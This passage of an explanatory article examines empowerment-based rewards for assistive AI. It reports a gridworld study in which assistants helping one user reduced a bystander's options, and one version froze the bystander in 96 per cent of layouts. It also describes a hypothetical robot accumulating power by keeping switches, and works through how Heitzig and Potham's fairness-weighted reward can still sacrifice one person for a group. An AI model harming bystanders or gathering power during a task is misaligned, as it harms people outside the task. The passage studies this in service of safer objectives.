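Protecting people's reach doesn't keep the robot's own reach low either. In another example, the robot opens boxes in which fewer than half of the switches have labels that people can read. It hands over the switches with readable labels and moves on to the next box, keeping the rest because handing them over would take time and help nobody. Since it keeps most of the switches, the robot gains more power from each box than the person does.

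These cases are hand calculations. The 2025 paper's one experiment used a small grid with a robot, a simulated person and a locked door. Every open cell was a possible goal for the person, and the robot got no reward for the person's actual goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. So the objective can produce a useful sequence of actions, but the experiment couldn't test how the robot weighs people against each other, because the grid had only one person.

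### One person's reach against another's

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied how helping a user affects a bystander. They generated five-by-five grids in which boxes hemmed in the user, and trained an assistant to help. One version maximised the user's effective empowerment over three steps, and the other inferred the user's goal and helped with it. The table shows how often the bystander's effective empowerment was lower than under an assistant that acted at random, with 100 layouts for each row.

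| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The definition counts any drop, however small. If an assistant were equally likely to help or harm the bystander, the rate would be about 50 per cent, so most of these figures are weak evidence of systematic harm, but the 96 per cent is strong evidence. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The other assistant had less reason to do so because it already assumed that the bystander moved randomly when it calculated the user's empowerment.

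The assistant could also do harm by leaving things as they were. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner where the user's goal never appeared, and the assistant learned to leave the box there.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues rewarded the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this reward on a separate set of 110 layouts. In 106 of them, the assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user achieved significantly less.

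A plain sum also permits very unequal results. If the user goes from 2 bits to 5 and the bystander from 2 bits to none, the sum rises from 4 to 5. Heitzig and Potham instead give the robot the reward

$$U(s)=-\Big(\sum_h X_h(s)^{-\xi}\Big)^{\eta}$$

at each step, with $\xi=1$ and $\eta$ slightly above 1. The robot favours actions with a higher discounted total, without always taking the best one. The parameter $\eta$ discourages it from sacrificing power at one time for power at another. Within a step, a smaller sum inside the brackets is better. For the user and the bystander, the sum starts at $1/4+1/4$, or 0.5, and rises to $1/32+1$, or 1.03, so the robot would reject the change.

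Heitzig and Potham chose $\xi=1$ to protect a person's last binary choice. If two people have two options each, each person's term is 1/2 and the sum is 1. Reducing one person to a single option raises that person's term to 1, so no gain for the other can make up for it. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) turn this into an axiom about two equally powerful people and derive an aggregate that ranks situations the same way. They leave empirical tests to a companion paper.

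With three people, the protection fails. If each has two options, the sum is 1.5. If the robot leaves one person with a single option and gives the other two five options each, the sum falls to $1+1/5+1/5$, or 1.4, so the robot prefers to leave that person without a choice. In general, this can happen once more than $2^\xi-1$ others stand to gain. With $\xi=5$, that means at least 32 others. A higher $\xi$ therefore protects the individual against larger groups, but at any finite $\xi$ a large enough group can still outweigh the individual.
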